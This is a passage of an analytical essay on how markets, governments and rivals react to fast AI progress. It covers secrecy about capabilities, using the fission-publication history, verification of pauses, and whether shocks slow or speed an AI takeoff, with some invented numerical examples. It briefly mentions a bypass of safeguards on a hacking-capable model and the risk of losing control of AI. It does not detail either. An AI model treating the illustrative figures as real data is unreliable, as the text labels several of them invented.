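Other links are easier to trace. Huang's resignation contributed to Nvidia's fall, which pulled down the whole index because Nvidia is such a large part of it. In future, contagion could spread through CoreWeave's debts. Dong reports that CoreWeave is the only tenant behind seven of 20 high-yield data centre bonds, or $14.1 billion of the $45.6 billion total. If it stopped paying rent, the developers that issued those bonds could default. Investors already price in this dependence. In late September, the bonds that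 depended on CoreWeave had an average spread of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for those that depended on Amazon. A downgrade of Oracle's credit rating could also spread trouble, by forcing institutions that are allowed to hold only safer bonds to sell Oracle's.

A handful of AI shocks is too few to show how much each mechanism matters. In a long series, the branching ratio equals the share of shocks that earlier ones triggered. If an analyst had ten shocks and knew that earlier ones had triggered exactly five, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would still run from about 0.19 to 0.81, so one shock could lead to between 1.2 and 5.3 shocks in total, including itself. Nobody knows which shocks triggered which, and the result also depends on what the analyst counts as one shock. The sell-off of November 2026 could be a single shock that lasted two weeks or two separate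 crashes with a scandal in between.

A recent shock is a reason to expect another whether shocks trigger one another or share a cause, so the distinction hardly matters for short-term forecasting. It matters more for preventing them. If shocks are contagious, a government that rescues a failing data centre company may also avert the failures that would have followed. If tight credit is the common cause, the rescue leaves other companies as exposed as before, and lower interest rates would help more.

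## Hiding AI progress from rivals

A lab or a government might prevent some shocks by hiding the AI progress that would provoke them. Rivals, investors and voters can't react to an advance they don't know about. But they may notice that the news has stopped and suspect the worst, as a Soviet physicist did after American scientists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940.

### The silence on fission

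In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction could follow and a bomb might be possible. Early in 1939 he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing fission research. He came close to succeeding, as the historian Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Several American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. The team doubted that everyone would comply, feared that others would publish first, and wrongly believed that an American group had already announced the key result. On 22 April 1939 the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began official research,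 and the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that pointed to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. Enrico Fermi had found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it would work in a reactor. He thought secrecy absurd but kept the result quiet at a colleague's request. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's route without seeing its connection to bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

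Georgy Flerov helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own. He joined the military after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, but he still wanted his country to resume nuclear research. A review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books (1995) describes how Flerov found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. He sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov didn't answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. On 28 September the Soviet government ordered scientists to resume work on uranium.

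Flerov's letter to Stalin may not have caused that order, since it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it (Nuclear Museum, *Georgy Flerov*). Flerov also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for the wartime leadership, and Kaftanov later proposed restarting the work. But spies had sent the government a British report that judged a bomb feasible, which was better evidence than the missing papers. Chernyshev (2025), of Russia's nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, calls such intelligence "paramount" between 1941 and 1945, but thinks faster decisions before August 1945 would hardly have sped up the bomb because the country lacked uranium.

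Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date the disappearance of atomic papers to the end of 1940. The Soviet order therefore came about 21 months after the papers disappeared. That delay is longer than an 18-month takeoff, although the German invasion explains much of it.

Rivals would probably soon notice if an AI lab stopped releasing models. If a lab released major models at random times, at the 2025 rate of about four a year, there would be about a 14% chance of no release in any given six months. A rival government that initially saw a 10% chance that the lab had started a secret programme and stopped releasing models should therefore raise its estimate to about 45% after six months without a release. A lab can avoid this suspicion by continuing to release weaker models while keeping its strongest ones secret.

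### What AI companies keep to themselves

The leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they use some of them in their own research before anyone outside has access. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. A lab can also partly hide a model, as Anthropic did when it publicised Mythos's hacking skills but restricted access to the model.

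Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a gap of about 1.2 months between internal and public models. A gap of that length hides much more progress when AI is advancing quickly. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, it covers less than 2% of the capability index at the start and about 29% at the end.

Outside evaluators can see some of this hidden progress. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it remove confidential information and ask for publication delays. The American government's framework may not cover models that a lab keeps for its own use.

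A rival government can study a lab's released models and published evaluations. It can also estimate the lab's computing power by watching its data centres go up and working out roughly how many chips they hold. To learn what unpublished progress the lab has made with those chips, it needs spies or a leak.

### When concealment makes restraint harder

A state can't frighten or reassure a rival with a capability the rival doesn't know about, but revealing the capability may help the rival counter it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states are more willing to reveal a secret military capability if they have others that could do the same job and if they expect the rival to have no effective response. By that reasoning, a state would want to hide an AI's knowledge of particular software flaws, because a rival can repair the flaws once it learns of them. General skill at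 AI research is a harder case, because a rival that hears of it may be unable to counter it but may try to copy it.

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists both hiding AI facilities and being open about them as ways to prevent an attack. Hiding a facility makes it harder to hit, while openness may convince a rival that it has no need to attack, but it's difficult to do both for the same project. Deterrence through sabotage also depends on openness. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it is stable only if rivals can see into each other's projects.

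Openness about capabilities has limits too, because inspectors can count a state's chips but can't verify its intentions. In a model by Patell and Guest, both states know what a decisive strategic advantage would allow the leader to do, but only the leader knows whether it would do it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how secrecy affects restraint between two AI companies. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, but both would lose everything in a disaster. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. If neither company moves faster than g, there is no danger. New models stay hidden for a fixed time, L, before the companies deploy them and start earning money.

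If one company secretly races while the other keeps to the safe speed, the first will have a lead of (1 − g) × L by the time the second finds out. The second can then race too, but the lead remains. A longer delay in detection makes cheating more profitable, and if the delay is long enough, the threat of a race no longer deters it.

How much secrecy is possible before restraint breaks down depends on how dangerous racing is. The table uses settings from one of the paper's illustrations, in which the safe speed is half the top speed, and assumes that the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Time in the model has no calendar unit, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

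| Disaster hazard while racing | Longest hidden period that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, because the companies race even if nothing is hidden |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

At a hazard of 0.9, companies can maintain restraint through a hidden period about seven times as long as at 0.6, because a company gains less from a lead it may not survive to use. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through evaluators who work inside the labs. The disaster in their model comes from AI itself, so the result applies to attacks or market panics only if companies expect their own racing to provoke them.

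Detecting a rival's stop faster doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers companies that can stop development for good but doubt whether their rival ever would. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If it travels somewhat faster, each may wait for the other to stop first, since they lose less by waiting when confirmation comes quickly. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible, and only still faster detection makes it possible again.

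### Verifying a pause

Governments could agree to limits on AI and check each other's compliance, but checking reveals secrets. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear facilities are easy to recognise and have few other uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same software running on the same kind of computer. Inspectors would need extensive access to both the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, through watermarks or separate hardware.

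Katzke and Futerman also doubt that general arms control for AI would work, but they are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence. Countries could keep the computers that train the most advanced models separate from those that run military AI, so inspectors of the training computers would learn little about the military ones.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long such a pause could last. In one example, one country starts six months behind the other. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly keeps going, the follower catches up in 12 months. Both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that started cheating later would catch up faster. If it started 24 months into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months.

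The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs, and monitoring costs money. In the example, an agreement stops being worthwhile to both sides once the time to respond falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries couldn't agree to one at all if it cost twice as much.

Those costs cover only the resources spent on monitoring. Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country, for example by showing an attacker where to aim. The pause would be shorter with that danger included. Halving the price of inspections would also help less if most of the burden came from the secrets they revealed.

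### Small surprises and large ones

A lab that hides its progress risks revealing it all at once. Whether that is worse than revealing it gradually depends on whether people's reactions grow faster than the size of the surprise.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that revealing a share s of the takeoff as a single surprise adds s^m to the cumulative hazard of a shock, and that m is 2. An open lab that reveals its progress in ten equal steps adds 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, which gives about a 10% chance of a shock. Revealing everything at once adds 1, which gives about a 63% chance.

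A secretive lab can cause a shock only if it is exposed, in which case the chance of a shock is 63%. Secrecy is safer than openness only if the chance of exposure is below about 15%.

If m is 1, reactions are proportional to the surprise. Ten steps of 0.1 each then provoke a total reaction of 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as one full revelation. Exposure is therefore no worse than openness would have been, and any chance of staying hidden is a gain, so hiding is the better strategy.

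| Exponent m | Chance of a shock from ten small revelations | Chance from one full revelation | Hiding pays if the chance of staying hidden exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 63% | 57% |
| 2 | 10% | 63% | 85% |
| 3 | 1% | 63% | 98% |

The result also depends on the chance that a full revelation causes a shock. With m at 2, if that chance were 10% instead of 63%, the lab would need to be about 90% sure of staying hidden. If it were 95%, being 73% sure would be enough.

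The example makes secrecy look worse by assuming that any leak comes at the end, when the lab is hiding all of its progress. A leak halfway through would reveal only half of it, adding 0.25, or about a 22% chance of a shock. If a leak were equally likely at any capability level, and the lab then revealed its remaining progress gradually, the average chance of a shock after a leak would be about 29%. The lab would then need to be only about 68% sure of staying hidden.

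There is little evidence on the real exponent. Most model releases have barely moved markets, but DeepSeek's R1 set off a crash. An exponent above 1 would produce this pattern, though a single crash could have many other explanations.

### What secrecy costs

The calculation assumes that a hidden project causes no alarm until someone exposes it. But rivals may assume the worst about what they can't see, which adds a state hazard. In January 1950 President Harry Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of a committee chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Supporters of the bomb had argued that the Soviet Union might be ahead. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that the United States had no information about the Soviet programme until the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test in August 1953, and assumed that the Soviets were working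 as hard as they could. In early 1954 Soviet scientists were still spending effort on an unworkable design, alongside the one they had tested.

Secrecy also keeps useful information from allies. Fermi's carbon result stayed hidden from the British as well as the Germans, and British scientists followed French refugees in treating carbon as an unlikely choice for reactors. Secrecy about AI could keep people from being warned of danger. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos, for example, other companies would have had less reason to fix their software quickly. Voters and legislators need even more notice, because they act slowly.

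A leak can come when little time is left to respond. A government that learned of Gan's 18-month takeoff in month 15 would have three months to decide what to do, with half of the progress still to come. Powell's argument about war is most worrying here, because sudden shifts in power are the hardest to settle without war. A rising state that hides a gradual shift makes it sudden for its rival and loses the years in which it could have offered compensation.

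### The case for secrecy

The same history also provides the strongest support for secrecy. Joliot's publication in 1939 prompted official research in Britain and Germany. In 1940 Fermi withheld a carbon result that could have helped Germany greatly. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The silence harmed the United States at most by giving an earlier start to a Soviet project that spies would probably have prompted anyway and that a uranium shortage held back.

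Visible American progress also provoked the Soviet Union after the war. According to Holloway, intelligence from the United States first interested Soviet leaders in the hydrogen bomb, and Truman's decision to develop it and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 made their own programme more urgent. A rival that assumes the worst may work as hard as it can whether or not it can see such progress, but it works more effectively if it knows what its opponent has learned.

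Secrecy would also help a leading lab keep its lead. In Gan's example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Under Gan's equations, the follower would catch a paused leader in 12 months with diffusion and in about 20 months without it. In practice, secrecy would stop only part of the diffusion, but even a few extra months would give the leader more time to pause for safety.

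AI secrets might also need to last only as long as the takeoff. For an 85% chance of keeping a secret for 18 months, a lab would need to hold the risk of a leak below about 0.9% a month. If a 68% chance were enough, it could accept a risk of about 2% a month. If the secret held to the end, a rival would learn of the shift in power too late for a preventive attack to make sense. That outcome would be peaceful, but the rival, and perhaps the leading state's own public, would have had no say in it.

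Past leaks suggest that even 2% a month is optimistic. Soviet spies infiltrated both the British and the American atomic bomb projects. A hacker stole details of OpenAI's designs in 2023, when AI was a less valuable target than it is now. A takeoff would also involve thousands of employees, several competing companies and data centres that anyone can see.

A lab can reduce the conflict between secrecy and openness by hiding its methods while revealing how capable its AI is. Keeping technical details such as Fermi's figure for carbon secret probably worked. The existence of a bomb project was harder to hide, and Flerov guessed it from the lack of fission papers in the journals. An AI lab could let evaluators publish what its internal models can do and how fast they are improving, while protecting the models' weights and its research. Rivals would then have less reason to imagine something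 worse, and new advances would surprise them less.

A lab that reports only that it has a new ability still shows its rivals that the ability is within reach. Soviet bomb designers benefited in the same way after 1945 from knowing that a bomb would work. The lab could also provoke its own government, as Anthropic may have done by publicising what Mythos could do.

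## What the cases share, and whether shocks slow or speed takeoff

Nine episodes have enough public documentation to compare. The last column is a judgement of how far an advance in the technology itself explains each episode.

| Case | Trigger | Who acted | Response lag | Size | Effect on pace | Link to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak raid, 1981 | Unfinished Iraqi reactor | Israel | About 7 years | One reactor | Iraq started again, partly in secret | Moderate |
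| First US chip controls, 2022 | Expected military uses of AI | US government | None; officials acted in advance | China's supply of the best AI chips | Slowed Chinese labs | Moderate |
| Crash after DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Cheap, capable Chinese model | Investors | 7 days | $590 billion off Nvidia in a day | No visible slowing | Moderate |
| Software slump, early 2026 | AI agents for office work | Investors | Days | About $1 trillion | No visible slowing | Moderate |
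| Iranian strikes on AWS, 2026 | American and Israeli assault on Iran | Iran | Days | Three data centres | Negligible | Weak |
| Copying of Claude, 2026 | Models open to the public | Chinese AI companies | As little as a day | About 190 million exchanges | Sped up the copiers | Strong |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Bypass of safeguards on a model skilled at hacking | US government | 1 to 66 days | Two models, up to 18 days | At most 17 days' delay for one lab | Strong |
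| Data centre backlash, 2024–26 | Construction and power bills | Residents and governors | Months to years | $260 billion cancelled in 2026 | Small so far | Weak |
| Sell-off of November 2026 | Doubt that AI will earn enough | Investors | Unclear | S&P 500 down 4.4% in a day | Lower spending forecasts for small cloud firms | Weak |

Sabotage of a rival's AI project has no row because there is no well-known case of it.

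### Capability, beliefs and spending

Capability was the clearest trigger in two cases. MiniMax began copying a new Claude model within a day. American officials acted against Fable 5 because its underlying model was so good at hacking, but only after its safeguards had failed.

More often, people reacted to what they thought the technology would become. Washington restricted chip exports eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. Israel bombed a reactor that could not yet have produced a nuclear weapon. Nvidia's shares fell a week after R1's release, when more people were paying attention to it. Some software shares fell after a fictional memo that contained no news.

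AI spending was behind both the backlash and the November sell-off. Residents objected to data centers and higher utility bills, and investors doubted that the data centers would earn back their cost. The war in the Gulf had other causes, but AI spending had put more targets there.

These differences affect how the hazard grows during a takeoff. The four biggest buyers of AI infrastructure spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate, their spending would rise about 2.5-fold in 18 months, while the speed of progress in Gan's 18-month takeoff rises about 28-fold. A hazard that depends on construction would grow slowly however fast AI improved, so its speed exponent would be close to 0. But a hazard that depends on beliefs can jump at any time, so no constant exponent fits it.

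Large financial losses did not mean large delays. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost about $1.8 trillion on 5 November (Linford, 2026, *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout*). A week later, Nvidia lost $546 billion when the market opened after Jensen Huang's resignation (Linford, 2026, *Claude unlocks Gödel's notebooks as research gates give way*). Each loss was larger than the value of all the data centre projects that developers cancelled in 2026. Yet investors were still willing to buy two weeks after the first sell-off, when Anthropic's shares closed 17% up on their first day (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*).

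The fastest actors mostly used a tool they already had, such as a sell order, a letter to a company or an export rule prepared in advance, and did little lasting damage to AI development. The chip controls are the exception, because officials moved early and kept them in place. The controls have probably slowed their target more than anything else in the table. Air forces and voters took far longer to act and went after physical facilities.

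No shock in the table stopped frontier AI progress, even briefly. Each one affected one company, one country or one part of the market while the rest carried on. Even Anthropic, the company at the centre of the June withdrawal, seems to have recovered quickly. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that, by early November, evaluators thought the company's pace had doubled.

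### When faster progress arrives later

A shock could in principle be much worse than these. Suppose that each one halts all progress for L months, and that the monthly hazard while progress is under way is a × s^n, where s is speed relative to a baseline of 1 and n is the speed exponent. Each month of progress then brings a × s^n shocks on average, and each shock adds L months of standstill. One month of progress therefore takes 1 + a × L × s^n months on the calendar, so

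average speed = s / (1 + a × L × s^n)

The table assumes a hazard of 5% a month at baseline speed and a halt of six months. Both numbers are invented.

| Speed between shocks | Average speed if n = 0 | Average speed if n = 1 | Average speed if n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 1.82 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 7.69 | 2.50 | 0.32 |

If n is 1, going faster always helps, but each further increase in speed helps less. Average speed can never exceed 1/(a × L), or 3.3 times the baseline, because a very fast developer spends nearly all its time recovering from shocks. If n is 2, average speed peaks at about 0.91, when the speed between shocks is about 1.8. In that case, a developer that goes four times as fast as the baseline arrives later than one that never accelerated.

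With n at 2, a takeoff that would last 18 months undisturbed takes an average of 23.4 months at baseline speed, 19.8 at double speed and 26.1 at quadruple speed. But a developer moving at quadruple speed has a 3% chance of avoiding every shock and finishing in four and a half months, and one who cares only about being first might take that chance.

Racing lowers a developer's average speed only if shocks are both severe and sensitive to speed. Six months is far longer than any halt in the cases. With an 18-day halt, about as long as the withdrawal of Fable 5, average speed would peak at 2.9 times the baseline, when the developer moves almost six times as fast as the baseline between shocks.

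A halt to research also delays takeoff by less than the length of the halt if chips keep arriving, because the lab restarts with more of them. Under the equations in Gan's paper on racing labs, a six-month halt delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by 2.4 months if it comes at the start, 4.4 months if it begins in month 12 and 5.2 months if it begins in month 15.

The extra compute also makes the restart faster. After a six-month halt at the start, progress at each capability level would be 15% to 41% faster than without it. If n is 2, the risk of another shock per unit of capability would rise by the same percentages. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project warns that this could happen on a larger scale, because an international agreement would leave a great deal of compute unused for research, and a very fast takeoff could follow if the agreement collapsed. Its scenario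 for such an agreement therefore includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Shocks that reduce the supply of chips work differently, and estimates of their effect vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies AI time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its model, better algorithms come from spending on compute, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute, AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. But the model rules out AI accelerating progress by improving its own software, and by November 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. A chip shortage in a real takeoff would therefore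 probably cause much less delay than the model implies.

### Why a lab would still race

Even if racing delays everyone, a single lab may have no reason to slow down. Suppose there are three labs, the hazard depends on their average speed, and every shock halts all three. If one lab goes 1% faster, the average speed rises by a third of 1% and the hazard by about n/3 of 1%. The lab gains 1% in speed and always loses less than n/3 of 1% to extra halts. If n is 2, the lab therefore gains by accelerating at any speed, even when all three would be better off slowing down. In general, a lab in this situation has a reason to hold back only if the exponent n is greater than the number of labs.

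Gan finds the same kind of gap between private and shared incentives when the risk is losing control of AI. In the calibration, a 0.25% cut in the cumulative hazard would justify another month of delay under a common rule, whereas each racing lab would require an 8.3% cut. Most of that difference comes from the labs' desire to win customers, and a shared risk of outside shocks would not remove that desire.

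### Sputnik and the scare that raises effort

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials already knew much about Soviet rocketry, and the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile that August. The launch made the threat obvious to the public. President Dwight Eisenhower thought much of the reaction was exaggerated, but he accepted more defence spending than he believed the country needed.

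Within months of Sputnik's launch, the United States set up NASA and ARPA, a military research agency meant to prevent further technological surprises (National Academies, *The Evolution and Impact of Federal Government Support for R&D*). Congress doubled federal research spending in four years and tripled funding for basic research (The Science Coalition, *Federal Funding of Scientific Research*). By 1966 NASA alone received 4.4% of the federal budget, more than welfare or education, according to the history of science magazine *Distillations*.

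Sputnik doesn't explain all of this growth. The National Academies attribute the rise in medical research in the late 1950s to powerful supporters in Congress, campaigners and promising science. Federal support for non-military research later fell by nearly 22% after inflation between 1966 and 1975, as the Vietnam War took money and the Moon programme wound down.

If scares raise effort, shocks could feed on themselves. Suppose that each shock permanently raises the speed of progress by 20%, and that the hazard is proportional to speed, starting at 5% a month. The first shock comes after 20 months on average. The next gap averages 16.7 months, then 13.9, and so on. The expected gaps sum to

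20 × (1 + 1/1.2 + 1/1.2² + …) = 20 / (1 − 1/1.2) = 120 months

so the formula packs an unlimited number of shocks, and unlimited speed, into about ten years. Budgets, chips and the number of researchers would stop this long before then, as the cuts after 1966 did.

The effect is much smaller over a short takeoff. An 18-month takeoff would have 0.9 shocks on average, and the boosts in effort that follow them would shorten it to about 16.7 months. If each shock also halted work for six months first, the takeoff would average 22.1 months. The halts and boosts cancel out when each halt lasts about six weeks. A shock like the 18-day withdrawal would speed up the takeoff on average if it stopped all work while it lasted and raised effort by a fifth afterwards.

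In Gan's model, the speed of progress rises only with the square root of research compute, so going a fifth faster takes 44% more compute. Doubling compute, as Congress doubled research budgets, would raise speed by 41%.

DeepSeek's R1, which people at the time compared to Sputnik, is the obvious test of whether AI scares work the same way. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* (2025) argues that the two reactions were opposites. After Sputnik the United States spent more on science and welcomed foreign talent, while after R1 President Trump proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40% and the National Science Foundation by 56%. The post concedes that the big technology companies now spend over $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the federal government does.

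That concession matters more for AI than the proposed cuts, because companies pay for most AI research. Their spending plans rose after R1, but they were already rising quickly, so R1 may have had little effect. The US government could also deny China chips, whereas in 1957 it could not deny the Soviet Union rockets. It required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China 11 weeks after R1. A government that can slow its rival has less need to speed up its own work, so an AI scare may lead to a chip ban rather than a space programme like the one that followed Sputnik.

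### Testing both against the response lag

Half of the capability gain in Gan's 18-month takeoff comes in the last three months. Suppose an alarming advance occurs at the halfway point in capability, shortly after month 15, and people respond as quickly as they did in earlier cases.

| Response | Lag | Capability index when the response arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-off after R1 | 7 days | 0.52 |
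| Chinese export controls after an American rule | Up to 10 days | 0.53 |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, counted from the announcement of Mythos | 66 days | 0.80 |
| H20 licences after R1 | 11 weeks | 0.88 |
| A law or regulation | 6 months | The takeoff has ended |
| Israel's strike on Syria's reactor after it obtained photographs of the site | About 6 months | The takeoff has ended |

To take hold by the halfway point, a brake that takes six months to work would have to start in month 9, when the index was only about 0.18. A government would therefore have to act on a forecast, as Washington did with its first chip controls.

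A longer takeoff wouldn't necessarily help. When Gan refits the model to a 36-month takeoff, compute grows 64-fold instead of eightfold. The second half of the capability gain still takes only about four months, so a six-month brake that began at the halfway point would still miss it.

The accelerator has the same problem if it depends on new money. Budgets that doubled every four years, as they did after Sputnik, would rise by only about 30% in 18 months. In Gan's model, that makes progress about 14% faster by the end. Labs can respond more quickly by moving chips from customers to capability research. Raising research's share of compute from 50% to 95%, the most the model allows, would shorten an 18-month takeoff to 14.6 months. If labs waited until month 15 to do this, they would finish only about three weeks early.

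A late shock can slow a takeoff more than it can speed it up. An immediate six-month halt in month 15 adds 5.2 months, while even an all-out sprint from the same date saves less than one. A shock before the takeoff can do more to speed it up, because there is time to build more chips in response. A scare that doubled the labs' compute before the start would shorten the takeoff to about 14.4 months and probably bring its start forward, so the shocks most likely to speed up AI may already have happened.

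### Brakes that do not wait for a shock

Governments could avoid the lag by deciding on a response in advance. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support developing tools for deliberately slowing AI. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation.

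Its analysis also shows why limiting labs to a constant share of their compute for research works poorly: most of the extra time comes at low capability, when it is least useful. In a rough check using Gan's equations, cutting the research share from 50% to 12.5% halves the speed at any given moment and adds 8.6 months to the takeoff, but only about three weeks of that falls in the second half of the capability gain.

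As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests letting labs use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI improves, the further the permitted models fall behind the best ones, so the rule would constrain a fast takeoff more than a slow one. It would do this without anyone having to notice an advance or agree that it is alarming. But auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research, and the companies would have a strong incentive to dispute their decisions.

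### Whether shocks would be a useful brake

The best argument that wars, crashes and revolts would slow AI just when it became dangerous is indirect. It comes from Gan's model, in which the number of competitors has a large effect on speed. Three labs devote 50% of their compute to capability research and finish in 18 months, while two labs devote 11% and finish in 27.7. A crash that bankrupted one of three labs could therefore slow the other two by almost ten months, far more than the crash would slow them directly. In practice the survivors might buy the failed lab's chips and hire its staff, which the model does not allow for.

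An accidental delay reduces risk less than a planned one, though. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a pause lowers the risk of losing control of AI only because safety research continues. By its formula, a six-month halt at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 57% if safety research goes on as usual and labs then resume at their old pace. If safety research stops too, as it might in a war or a bankruptcy, the chance stays at about 75%.

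A late halt can do harm, because the existing model is already dangerous and less development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Gan calculates that an extra month of delay stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. That cutoff moves to month 16.7 if labs shift their research compute to safety during the pause, and to month 14.8 if they give it all to customers. Under the same formula, a six-month halt starting in month 17 would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 86%, even if safety research continued. This assumes that the dangerous model stays in use. A shock that took it offline, such as a power cut or a government order, would remove much of the added risk.

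### Whether shocks would feed the race

The case that shocks speed up the AI race begins with how people respond to falling behind. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

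Abiri thinks the sacrifice achieves little because leads in AI disappear so fast. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But the gap on the Special Competitive Studies Project's index widened again during 2025, so a lead may be worth somewhat more than he thinks.

Scares are not the only reason for the deregulation. On 23 January 2025, four days before the DeepSeek crash, President Trump signed the order that Abiri cites as typical of this attitude. R1 gave supporters of deregulation a better argument, but they had already chosen the policy.

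*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) offers a theoretical reason why even a disaster might not stop a race. Suppose that deploying a powerful AI costs 1, has a 50% chance of being safe, and brings a prize worth V to whoever does it first. If it is unsafe, both rivals lose 10. The leader expects 0.5V − 5 − 1, while the follower gets no prize and expects −5. Both face the same expected loss from catastrophe, so leading is better than following whenever V is above 2. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is above 12. When V is between 2 and 12, each rival rushes to deploy even though it expects a net loss.

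Tan calls this range the suicide region. If an accident convinced both rivals that they would lose 20 rather than 10 in a catastrophe, they would still rush for any prize above 2, and the top of the range would rise to 22. Tan concludes that warning shots will not deter a race as long as the winner takes everything.

The conclusion depends on what people learn from the accident. If they also came to believe that the chance of safety was 25% rather than 50%, the threshold for rushing would double from 2 to 4, so some rivals would wait. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way and that the other side will deploy regardless. In an earlier model that Tan discusses, the players choose before the race begins, and restraint can be stable if the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. A shock before the takeoff may therefore do more to encourage cooperation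 than the same shock during it. A guaranteed prize for the loser would help in either case. In the example, promising the runner-up about 45% of the prize would make both rivals as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In the experiment, 338 participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

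Contrary to its designers' expectations, the experiment found that raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. But in the fullest analysis, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 80% higher if the opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful than players who were behind, although this result was only just significant, and only after allowing for each player's first move.

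These were exploratory findings from a simple game in which a player's recklessness endangered only that player, but they suggest that a shock could make a race more dangerous without making it faster. A lab that lost months to a court order or an air strike would resume work behind its rivals, and players in the experiment took more risks when they were behind. Its rivals would see it cutting corners and might copy it.

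### Who gets slowed

Slowing only some developers may favour the wrong ones. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company which pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Gan's racing model supports a weaker version of that argument. If one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but a common rule would cut it to 6%.

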